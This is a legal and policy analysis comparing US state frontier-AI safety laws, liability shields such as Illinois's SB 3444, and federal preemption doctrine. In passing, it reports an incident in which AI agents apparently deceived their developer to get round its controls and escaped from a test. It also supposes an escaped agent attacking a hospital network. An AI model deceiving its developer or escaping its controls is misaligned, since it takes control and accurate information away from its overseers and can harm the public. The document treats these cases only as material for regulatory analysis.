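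| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as amended RAISE Act |
| Independent audits | No | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No | No |
| Private right of action for victims | No | No | No | No |
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | March 19, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with safety plans and audits from 2028 |

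Counsel Stack's *§ 1424* (2026) gives March 19, 2026, as the effective date of New York's original text, eight days before Hochul signed its replacement. New York therefore seems to have banned unreasonably risky releases for only those eight days.

New York's drafters almost certainly worked from California's text. California's legislature listed AI's possible benefits as advances in "medicine, wildfire forecasting and prevention, and climate science". The amended bill in the New York State Senate (2026) has the same list, except that it ends with "climate modeling". The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4799* (2026) took the title of California's SB 53 and proposed a public computing cluster called ILCompute, modeled on California's planned CalCompute. That bill went to the House Rules Committee in February, and SB 315 became law instead as the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*,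 which still uses California's definition of catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois also added requirements of their own. New York requires large developers to register with its Department of Financial Services, disclose their major owners and help pay for the program. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to register. The department can also write rules and require further reports, so New York's law could become stricter without another vote. California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous reporting process for employees, with monthly updates, so the audits are Illinois's more important addition, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents Illinois's reporting process as going beyond California's protections.

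### Where the thresholds came from

The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The figure was provisional until the Commerce Department chose a better one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but SB 1047 had already adopted the number, and RAISE and SB 53 later did the same.

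Newsom vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it regulated models based on their size and cost, yet SB 53 uses the same computing threshold. It replaces SB 1047's $100 million training-cost test with one based on the company's revenue. The RAISE Act as passed would have fully covered a startup that spent $2 billion on training compute but had only $400 million in annual revenue, while SB 53 would exempt it from publishing a safety plan. The CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, objects that small companies can also build risky models. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledges that further legislation may be needed for that reason.

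The original RAISE Act also covered distilled models whose computing cost more than $5 million. In distillation, a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The amended act has no such rule, so it doesn't cover a distilled model if the developer stays below 10^26 operations, even if the model is nearly as dangerous as the larger one.

The harm threshold changed more than the computing threshold. SB 1047 referred to mass casualties or $500 million in damage. An earlier version of SB 53 required more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law lowered the number of people to 50 and counted serious injuries as well as deaths. A July bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses the same figures. The harm must come from a single incident, so the suicides in the lawsuits against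 OpenAI would not together count as a catastrophe under these laws.

New York also narrowed its definition of a reportable incident. The RAISE Act as passed covered a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

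The Hugging Face intrusion apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI probably did not have to report it to California as a loss of control. The state could argue that OpenAI had to report it because the agents had deceived the company to get round its controls, but that category excludes tests designed to elicit such deception and requires evidence of a materially increased catastrophic risk. The original New York definition would have fitted the incident much better.

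### What became of SB 1047's duties

SB 53 kept SB 1047's requirements for published safety plans and incident reports, its whistleblower protections, and its enforcement by the attorney general. It also covers risks from a company's internal use of its models, which matters now that an agent has escaped from a test.

SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, its checks on cloud customers and the state board that would have overseen audits. SB 53 also has no provision for damages, and its penalties are far smaller. For a model with $200 million in training compute, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of $20 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the SB 53 maximum is 0.2% of that revenue.

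The most important loss was the duty not to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Suppose a developer's plan allows it to release a model that can help novices build biological weapons if executives think the commercial benefits are large enough. The developer appears to comply with SB 53 if it publishes this plan, follows it and honestly reports its test results. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, adds that neither state requires any specific test. SB 53 would not stop the release, but a court could still find it negligent under ordinary tort law, and the plan might be useful evidence.

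An early New York State Senate version of the RAISE Act kept SB 1047's annual audits, its ban on contracts that shifted a developer's liability to customers, and its rule on affiliated companies. Legislators removed all three before passing the act.

New York's legislators kept the ban on unreasonably risky releases in the bill they sent to Governor Hochul (New York State Assembly, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), but her amendments removed it. Two state legislatures have now approved such a ban, and each time the governor blocked it.

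Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had a point, because the bill did not explain how to decide whether a risk was unreasonable. But courts apply similarly general standards in negligence cases, and instead of removing the duty, New York could have made the much smaller change of adding factors for courts to consider, as SB 1047 did.

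SB 1047 would have required audits from 2026, and an earlier version of SB 53 would have required them from 2030. California dropped the requirement, as New York had, but Illinois restored it. Illinois auditors will mainly check whether a developer complies with the law and its own plan. Their audits can reveal that a developer broke its commitments, but won't necessarily show that those commitments were adequate.

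SB 53 requires safety plans and punishes lies about them, as Anthropic proposed in 2024. It also penalises large developers for breaking their plans. It does not include the penalties that Anthropic would have accepted if a catastrophe occurred and the developer's plan was deficient.

### National standards, yardsticks and enforcement

Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three laws have effectively created a national standard, because developers will operate their models in all three states. This is plausible for safety plans, since a developer is unlikely to write one plan for Illinois and another for Texas, and anyone in the country can read what it publishes. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI supports the approach and calls it "reverse federalism".

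A state liability law would work differently. If California made developers pay for more kinds of harm, they might make their models safer for everyone, but a victim in Ohio would still usually have to sue under Ohio law. Companies can voluntarily follow California's safety practices in other states, but they have little reason to give victims there the rights that California gives its own.

The comparison with California's SB 53 weakened New York's law. CCIA used California's $1 million penalty to argue that New York's $10 million and $30 million penalties were too high, and the amended act sets the same $1 million penalty for a first violation. Illinois treated SB 53 as a minimum and added audits. A first law can therefore limit later ones or give them something to build on, depending on who has the votes.

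Lessons from enforcement cannot explain why other states have followed California so far. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois acted without California's first official reports on safety incidents and whistleblower complaints, which are not due until 2027. New York's own reports begin in 2028, so legislators considering similar bills may soon have better evidence than those two states had.

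### Why disclosure spread and liability did not

The evidence is clearest for the governors' role. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Hochul's memorandum records her agreement with New York's legislators to change the RAISE Act. Comparing the act's original and amended texts shows what changed but doesn't fully explain her reasons. Hochul complained about vague obligations, but that doesn't explain why the amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

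After his veto, Newsom also commissioned the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised SB 1047. The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended greater transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. The legislature credits the group by name in SB 53's findings, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says the law adopts key elements of the report. This is strong evidence that the report influenced California's choice of disclosure rules.

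The experts' report is weaker evidence about why liability disappeared. Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the new bills' focus on transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047, and says that they avoided that bill's most controversial provisions, such as liability. The veto of SB 1047 had already given legislators a reason to look for an alternative before the experts offered a respectable one. The report also supported independent evaluation, but the audits were still dropped from SB 53.

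Lobbying clearly affected the details of SB 53. To address opponents' concerns, legislators dropped the audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, also reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law. But SB 53 never contained SB 1047's release ban, so lobbyists could have kept the ban out only indirectly, by making Wiener doubt that he could pass it again.

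The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) says that technology companies spent millions lobbying against the RAISE Act. The release comes from one of the bill's sponsors, who had an interest in presenting the signing as a victory over powerful opponents. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* objected that the bill made developers responsible for other people's misuse.

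That objection overstated what the legislature passed. Under the final text, harm inflicted by another person counted only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor in it, the person's actions were a foreseeable and probable result, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Even then, the state could seek penalties and court orders, but victims gained no new right to damages. Developers' lobbyists still had good reason to oppose this limited version, because it would have let the state challenge a decision to release a model.

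The threat of federal override is the least supported cause. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that Hochul signed the act soon after Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation. The timing suggests that a law matching California's may have looked safer, but Hochul's stated objection was that the bill lacked specificity. Illinois then added audits despite the federal opposition. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, so the threat has not stopped legislators from proposing them.

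Disclosure also required little extra work from the companies the law covered. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The law made that practice compulsory and more consistent, which gave developers who already complied a reason to support a rule that would bind their competitors. Making developers pay for harm would have imposed a new and uncertain cost on them.

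The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a respectable case for starting with mandatory disclosure, which it argues suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing a fixed list of tests into a statute, but it is less persuasive against a duty of reasonable care, since what counts as reasonable can change with the technology.

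Legislators could also leave liability to the courts. SB 53 and both the original and amended versions of the RAISE Act preserve people's rights under existing law, so victims can still sue for negligence. SB 53's findings add that public safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care", a sentence copied by New York and by a bill in the Illinois General Assembly. In these texts, the duty of care that SB 1047 would have made enforceable is only a statement of what legislators hope developers will do. Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would shield developers from liability if they met certain conditions, including publishing a safety plan.

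These causes overlapped, and three states are too few to separate them statistically. All three also had Democratic governors and legislatures. *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, from the UC Davis Graduate School of Management, describes research into whether states influence their neighbours' AI policies, a harder question than whether one state copied another's wording.

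### Other laws that spread, and one that didn't

California's 2002 data-breach law is the closest precedent for SB 53's success. It required companies to notify Californians when somebody stole certain personal data. In 2005, the data broker ChoicePoint notified about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their information, and after a public outcry it notified about 110,000 people elsewhere. Legislators in other states could then ask why their residents should depend on a company's goodwill to learn of a breach. By 2018, every state had such a law.

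The duty to notify people that their data had been stolen was simple, and one scandal showed voters in states without such a law that they lacked this protection. SB 53's duty is also simple, but its effects are less visible to ordinary people. Someone who gets a letter about stolen data knows to check her bank account, but she can't do anything similar with a developer's safety plan.

Other states copied California's 2018 consumer privacy law less closely. Built In mentions that law and Illinois's 2008 law on biometric data, such as fingerprints, as state laws that might lay the groundwork for federal legislation. About twenty states now have broad consumer privacy laws, but most follow a simpler 2021 Virginia law. California lets consumers sue over certain data breaches, while Virginia leaves enforcement entirely to its attorney general. Illinois lets people sue over misuse of their biometric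 data, but Texas and Washington left that right out of their biometric laws. Other states were more willing to adopt the duties than the right to sue, as they have been with AI.

Colorado's 2024 AI law shows that a law can meet resistance even if it doesn't allow private lawsuits. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. Only the attorney general could enforce it. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it, and in 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 2026.

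Bills similar to Colorado's did badly in other states. Virginia's governor vetoed one in 2025, Connecticut's repeatedly failed, and Texas replaced an ambitious proposal with a narrower law that focuses on intentional discrimination. Colorado's law affected many employers, lenders and landlords that used AI, as well as the companies that built it. Those businesses had to work out what reasonable care meant for their own systems, and many had local representatives who could complain to legislators. The frontier laws, by contrast, cover only a few very large developers, most of which already had safety plans.

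Whether a law spread to other states seems to have depended more on the number of businesses affected, the cost of complying and the support of governors and leading developers than on criticism. The R Street Institute lists both Colorado's law and the RAISE Act among the ten worst kinds of state AI policy, yet only the frontier template spread.

California's vehicle emissions rules spread to other states even though they required expensive changes to cars. In 1967, Congress barred states from setting their own emissions standards for new cars but allowed an exception for California, which already had its own. Ten years later, it let other states adopt California's standards unchanged. More than a dozen did, which gave carmakers a large market for cars that met the stricter rules. State AI laws have spread without federal permission, but the emissions arrangement depended on it, and in 2025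 Congress and President Trump revoked approval for several of California's newer rules.

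## Laws that would shield developers from lawsuits

SB 53 and the laws modelled on it leave injured people free to sue, but a liability shield would bar some of those lawsuits. Legislators usually offer a shield in exchange for the developer publishing a safety plan or passing an outside inspection. Victims can normally still sue over deliberate harm, and sometimes over recklessness, but not over ordinary carelessness, which is the basis of most injury cases. Section 230 also shields online services, but it doesn't require them to publish a plan or pass an inspection.

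A shield shifts the loss from the developer to others without reducing it. If a careless developer's model causes $100 million in medical bills and lost wages, and a shield bars the victims' claims, the loss falls on the victims, their health insurers and public programmes such as Medicaid. The victims may also sue a deployer that the shield doesn't cover. In a state with joint and several liability, that deployer could end up paying the developer's share of the damages as well as its own.

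### Illinois's SB 3444

Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on February 4, 2026. Under the bill's published text, a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused in one of two ways. Either the model helped someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or it acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

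This definition excludes a hacker's use of a model to shut down a hospital network, because a person is directing the attack. If the developer's own agent escaped and did the same, the shield could apply, provided the damage was large enough. The bill would therefore have protected the developer in the case where it was arguably more to blame.

A model counted as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations or its computing cost more than $100 million. SB 1047 had required both, so this definition was broader. A broader definition in a liability shield protects more companies, whereas in a law that imposes duties it binds more of them.

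To qualify for protection, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and, when it released the model, a transparency report on its test results. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, danger thresholds, safeguards and security. The developer had to explain in it whether it used outside evaluators, but it was not required to use them. It could remove trade secrets from both documents.

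Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, writes that the bill had no measure to enforce the safety plan. No official could fine a developer for ignoring the plan, but a developer had to follow it before release to be protected from lawsuits, so one that skipped a promised test could lose that protection. The condition did not apply after release, so a developer that promised to monitor for misuse and then carelessly failed to do so would have kept its protection.

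A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's rules for general-purpose models or by letting a federal agency test its models. It would also comply with the bill by following another state's "substantially similar" safety framework. California's legislators preserved victims' existing rights when they passed SB 53, but a developer could have argued that obeying SB 53 protected it from claims in Illinois.

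### A careless developer and 100 deaths

Suppose a developer promises in its protocol to test whether its model can help people make biological weapons. Two employees with no training in biology spend an afternoon asking it questions, which it refuses to answer. The developer reports this accurately and releases the model. A terrorist later gets answers by rephrasing the questions, and 100 people die.

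Under ordinary negligence law, the families could argue that a reasonable developer would have hired biologists and tested for much longer. They would have to prove causation, but they might win. Under SB 3444, they would lose unless they proved recklessness, which would be difficult because the developer sincerely believed the model was safe. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that this is a very low standard for developers, since a company doing something highly dangerous is typically liable whatever its state of mind.

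If the attack had killed 99 people, seriously injured nobody else and caused less than $1 billion in property damage, SB 3444's shield would not have applied, and the families could have sued for negligence. This could have led to a trial in which the developer tried to prove that its model had hurt more people than the families claimed. The Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophic harm uses the same threshold of 100 deaths to make developers strictly liable instead of shielding them.

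The recklessness standard would also have strengthened the incentive not to look for risks. If the developer had hired biologists and released the model despite their warnings that it was dangerous, that would have been strong evidence of recklessness. The developer relied instead on two untrained employees, whose work produced no such evidence.

An Illinois shield would probably not have stopped families in Ohio from suing for negligence under Ohio law. A developer that wanted protection from claims over a nationwide disaster would need a federal shield.

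### OpenAI, Anthropic and the fate of the bill

OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444. In April, spokesperson Jamie Radice said the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Quartz, 2026). PPC Land described this as a notable shift, since OpenAI had mostly fought restrictive bills until then.

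Anthropic announced its opposition the same month. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, told Munis that the bill offered a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This was an exaggeration, because the shield did not cover smaller disasters or reckless and deliberate harm. Gabriel Weil, who has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, told Munis that the bill would give developers near-total protection from claims over extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

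Anthropic instead backed SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. As introduced, the bill required safety plans and yearly audits, and barred large developers from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. It also covered popular chatbots that children were likely to use. The text did not make developers liable if a model caused a child's death or severe emotional distress, although Munis reports that it would have. It required companies to plan for those harms and report deaths and injuries, and let the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer, or $50,000 from a chatbot provider. The bill gave families no new right to damages but preserved their existing rights.

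In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, she said OpenAI had supported the bill as a step towards consistent national standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence about the safe harbor for an endorsement.

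Her explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill. SB 3444 required developers to publish only if they wanted the shield, so without the shield the bill would have done almost nothing. Transformer also reports that the bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI".

Both companies then endorsed SB 315, the successor to SB 3261. SB 315 kept the earlier bill's audits but dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). SB 3444 never reached a vote. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that it missed a series of committee deadlines and went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22. In July, BillTrack50 (2026) still listed that as the bill's last action. The bill will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027 unless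 the Senate revives it.

### Certification in exchange for protection

California's SB 813 originally required more of developers in return for protection, because they had to show an outside body that they were careful. Under the version State Senator Jerry McNerney proposed in March 2025, the attorney general would choose private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a model was certified when it injured someone, the defendant would have a complete defence to claims for personal injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The defence would protect even reckless companies, and it would apply to a single injury as well as to a disaster.

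Academics and other experts who supported the bill argued that independent specialists could update safety standards faster than a government agency. Certification could also have given developers a reason to let outsiders examine their models, even though plaintiffs might use the results against them.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes how the bill's liability shield could have failed. In its example, a company buys a certified self-driving system, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian, and her family cannot sue the company or the developer. The committee also warned that certifiers would compete for customers by lowering their standards. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

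A certificate can also go out of date. Suppose a developer earns one in January, and researchers find a new way around the model's safeguards in March. The risk of a negligence suit would give the developer a reason to fix the problem quickly, but under SB 813 it could wait until the certifier threatened to withdraw the certificate. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* warns that lawmakers would decide too early what companies should do and who should check them.

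The Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that the shield was unnecessary because courts could already treat compliance with good standards as evidence of reasonable care. The group also argued that victims should be able to challenge the standards if they were poor. This is a strong objection, since a careful developer could still benefit from its certificate even if the certificate didn't end the case.

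In April 2025, McNerney agreed to weaken the shield. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the next version, under which a court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. The presumption would probably have changed little, because a plaintiff suing for negligence already has to prove carelessness. The committee held the bill back on May 23, 2025.

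The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) listed no protection from lawsuits among the provisions of the bill McNerney revived in January 2026. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the new version lacked "clear incentives". According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the bill changed further before both houses passed it on August 30, by 67 votes to 6 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate, and Newsom signed it on September 9.

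The final text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for approving auditors. Developers don't have to hire one, and an approved auditor can't accept a fee that depends on the result. If a model harms someone, an audit's use of a state-identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the lawsuit. A developer can show the jury its audit, but the victim can still argue that the auditor missed the danger, which is close to what the plaintiffs' lawyers wanted.

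### A federal shield for professional tools

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act covered a narrower set of cases. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced it on June 12, 2025, to protect developers when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers used their products to serve clients. LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) explains that a developer first had to publish a model card, which describes a model and its limits, and a specification of how the model should behave. The developer could withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and had to justify each omission in writing. These conditions were stricter than those in SB 3444, which let developers remove trade secrets even if they concerned safety.

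Senator Cynthia Lummis said her bill would create predictable standards without giving AI "blanket immunity" (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). Professionals would remain responsible for checking the AI's output, and BillTrack50 (2025) notes that developers could still be sued for fraud or deliberate misrepresentation.

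The case for a shield is stronger here than for a chatbot that anyone can use, because a professional has the training to spot mistakes and often has insurance. But suppose an AI tool misses a tumour on a scan. If the radiologist was careless, the patient can sue her for malpractice. If she used the tool as any competent radiologist would, she wasn't negligent, and the patient may have nobody to sue. This problem would get worse as tools became better than professionals at detecting problems, because professionals would be less able to check the results.

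The bill appears to have stalled. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no cosponsors, and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) still showed the bill in committee in June 2026.

### What happened with vaccines and guns

Congress has shielded other industries from lawsuits, and childhood vaccines are the best example for supporters of shielding AI developers. By the mid-1980s, families were filing more than 200 lawsuits a year over the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Two of its three American makers stopped selling it, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. In 1986 Congress created a compensation fund. A small tax on each dose now pays for it, and that tax is a much more predictable cost than lawsuits were.

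A family must first seek compensation from the fund, which doesn't require proof that the manufacturer was careless or the vaccine defective. The fund has paid more than $5 billion, although compensation for a death is limited to $250,000. The programme has also dealt with doubtful claims without ruining manufacturers. When thousands of families claimed that vaccines had caused their children's autism, its judges rejected the theory in test cases in 2009 and 2010.

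In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 bars lawsuits over a vaccine's design. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the ruling left nobody to ensure that manufacturers improved their designs as science advanced. The Food and Drug Administration must still approve a vaccine before anyone can sell it, but no federal agency has a similar power over frontier models. There is also little sign that lawsuits are driving AI developers out of business, as OpenAI has kept offering ChatGPT while facing dozens of them.

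A compensation fund can also leave most claimants unpaid. A 2005 law shields the makers of vaccines and treatments used in a public health emergency from almost all liability except for wilful misconduct. People filed more than 13,000 claims over COVID-19 products with the fund this law created, and by 2025 it had paid fewer than 100. An AI shield with a fund would therefore need workable rules of proof as well as money. The Price-Anderson Act at least guarantees a large sum after a nuclear accident, whereas SB 3444 included no fund.

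Congress gave the gun industry a shield from lawsuits on better terms than it gave vaccine makers. After dozens of cities sued gun companies, it passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act in 2005, which bars most lawsuits against manufacturers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with guns they made or sold. The companies did not have to make their products safer or pay into a fund in return, and the federal agency that oversees the safety of most consumer products has no authority over guns. The White House's proposal on third-party misuse of AI raises a similar question about whether developers should be liable for their users' crimes.

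The gun law has an exception that lets victims sue a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation helped cause their injuries. Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used it to argue that Remington's advertising violated Connecticut's consumer protection law, and Remington's insurers agreed to pay $73 million in 2022. New York and several other states have since passed laws designed to fit the exception. If Congress gave AI developers a shield with the same exception, victims might be able to sue a developer that knowingly broke a state safety law. Under a shield like SB 3444, which has no such exception, they would have to prove recklessness or show that the developer failed to meet the conditions for protection.

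## What Congress and the federal courts can do with a state's law

A liability shield in Illinois would not stop families in Ohio from suing, but Congress can change the law in every state at once. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal statute overrides any state law that conflicts with it, including tort law. When Congress legislates on a subject a state has already regulated, it has three main options.

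Congress can adopt the state's rule as a national minimum. The federal minimum wage works this way. Most employers must pay at least $7.25 an hour, and about thirty states require more. If Congress made SB 53's duties a national minimum, federal law would require large developers to publish safety plans, and Illinois could still demand yearly audits.

Congress can instead set a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more. In September 2003, California passed a law against junk email that let recipients sue for $1,000 per message. Before it took effect, Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, a weaker national law that displaced most of California's and gave ordinary recipients no right to sue. A federal ceiling copied from SB 53 would apply California's rules nationwide but end Illinois's audits.

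The last option is to displace state law without replacing it. In 1978, for example, Congress barred states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services because it wanted competition to set them. Some members of Congress tried something similar with AI in 2025 by adding a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, supporters cut the moratorium to five years before the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

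### Preemption, and why savings clauses matter to victims

Preemption is express when a federal statute spells out what states may not do. Even without such a clause, conflict preemption applies when a company can't obey both the federal and state laws, or when the state law would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve. Obstruction gives judges more discretion, because they have to decide what Congress's purpose was.

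A savings clause preserves named kinds of state law. For victims, it matters most whether the clause preserves the common law, the source of negligence and much of product liability. Three Supreme Court cases about other products show how much this depends on the clause's wording.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in a man's artery during heart surgery. Federal regulators had approved the catheter, and a federal statute barred states from imposing "requirements" on such devices that differed from the federal ones. The Court held that tort duties are requirements too, because a jury that finds a design defective is in effect demanding a different design. The statute had no clause preserving common-law claims, so the patient's family could not sue over the design.

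*Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) had the opposite outcome. A woman fell from a motorboat and its propeller killed her, and her husband sued the engine's maker for not fitting a guard. Under the federal boating statute, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce a law or regulation" on boat safety that differed from the federal rules. But the statute also provided that obeying the federal rules did not relieve anyone of liability at common law. The Court unanimously let the husband's suit proceed, reading "a law or regulation" to mean statutes and official rules.

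A savings clause doesn't always protect victims, however. Alexis Geier was seriously injured in 1992 when her Honda, which had no driver's airbag, hit a tree. The federal car safety statute also preserved common-law liability, and in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Court held that this saved her claim from express preemption. It still ruled against her, by five votes to four, on the ground of conflict preemption. Regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint while airbags were being phased in, and a verdict that Honda should have installed an airbag would have defeated that plan.

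Suppose Congress bars states from imposing "requirements" on how developers train AI models, and a family then sues because a developer trained its chatbot to agree too readily with a suicidal teenager. Without a savings clause, the developer could rely on *Riegel* and might get the case dismissed. If the statute had a savings clause, the developer would have to make an argument like Honda's in *Geier*, that Congress deliberately left the choice of safeguards to developers. The Court has since limited *Geier* to cases where preserving the manufacturer's choice was an important federal aim, but a statute that requires each developer to write its own safety plan gives the argument some support. Legislators who want victims to be able to sue should state explicitly that a developer can follow its federal plan and still be negligent.

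### Does a state AI law burden interstate commerce?

A company can also challenge a state law when Congress has not acted. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states, and courts have long inferred from this that a state may not discriminate against that trade or burden it excessively, a limit known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Andreessen Horowitz made this argument against SB 1047, and Elon Musk's company xAI later made it against Colorado's law on AI discrimination.

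*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) made it harder to challenge a state law for its effects on business in other states. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. Farmers elsewhere complained that California was dictating how they raised their animals. The Supreme Court held that effects in other states alone do not make a state law invalid. But most of the justices left room for challenges to laws whose burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds their local benefits.

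SB 53 looks fairly safe under that ruling. It treats developers in Texas and California alike, and writing a safety plan costs little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The objection is even weaker against ordinary negligence law, which states have applied to out-of-state manufacturers for more than a century.

A state ban on releasing dangerous open-weight models would be more vulnerable. A developer can stop offering a closed model in one state, but it can't publish weights on the internet for everyone except Californians. In practice, California's ban would therefore keep the model from people in Texas too. California could answer that the model would threaten Californians wherever it was released. Protecting them is a strong local interest, but a court might still find the burden on interstate commerce excessive.

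Congress can remove the objection by permitting states to regulate, as it did for insurance in 1945. A federal AI statute that expressly preserved stricter state laws could do the same.

### The executive order and the task force

After Congress rejected the moratorium, President Trump tried to restrain the states by executive order. The order, signed on December 11, 2025, called for a single national policy on AI. It threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with burdensome AI laws and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* points out that the order doesn't displace any state law by itself. States can keep enforcing their laws unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

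Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on January 9, 2026. Her memorandum, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), repeats the president's complaint about a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". Lee (2026) reports that the group's "sole responsibility" was to be challenging state AI laws. The president's order suggested two main arguments, that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it. The preemption argument is weak against frontier laws such as SB 53, because there are hardly any federal rules on frontier safety for them to conflict with.

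The Justice Department's first court action against a state AI law relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, not on either of the arguments above. xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, and the department moved to join the case on April 24, which Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) calls its first such intervention. The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado violated equal protection in two ways. The law required companies to prevent unintended differences in how their systems treated people of different races and sexes, and it exempted systems meant to increase diversity.

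Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) note in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the Justice Department's complaint didn't mention the law's effects on other states, and that its press statement didn't mention the task force. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on the company's request for an injunction. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the state had repealed the law by mid-July. The lawsuit may have hastened the repeal, but the state's leaders were already dissatisfied with the law.

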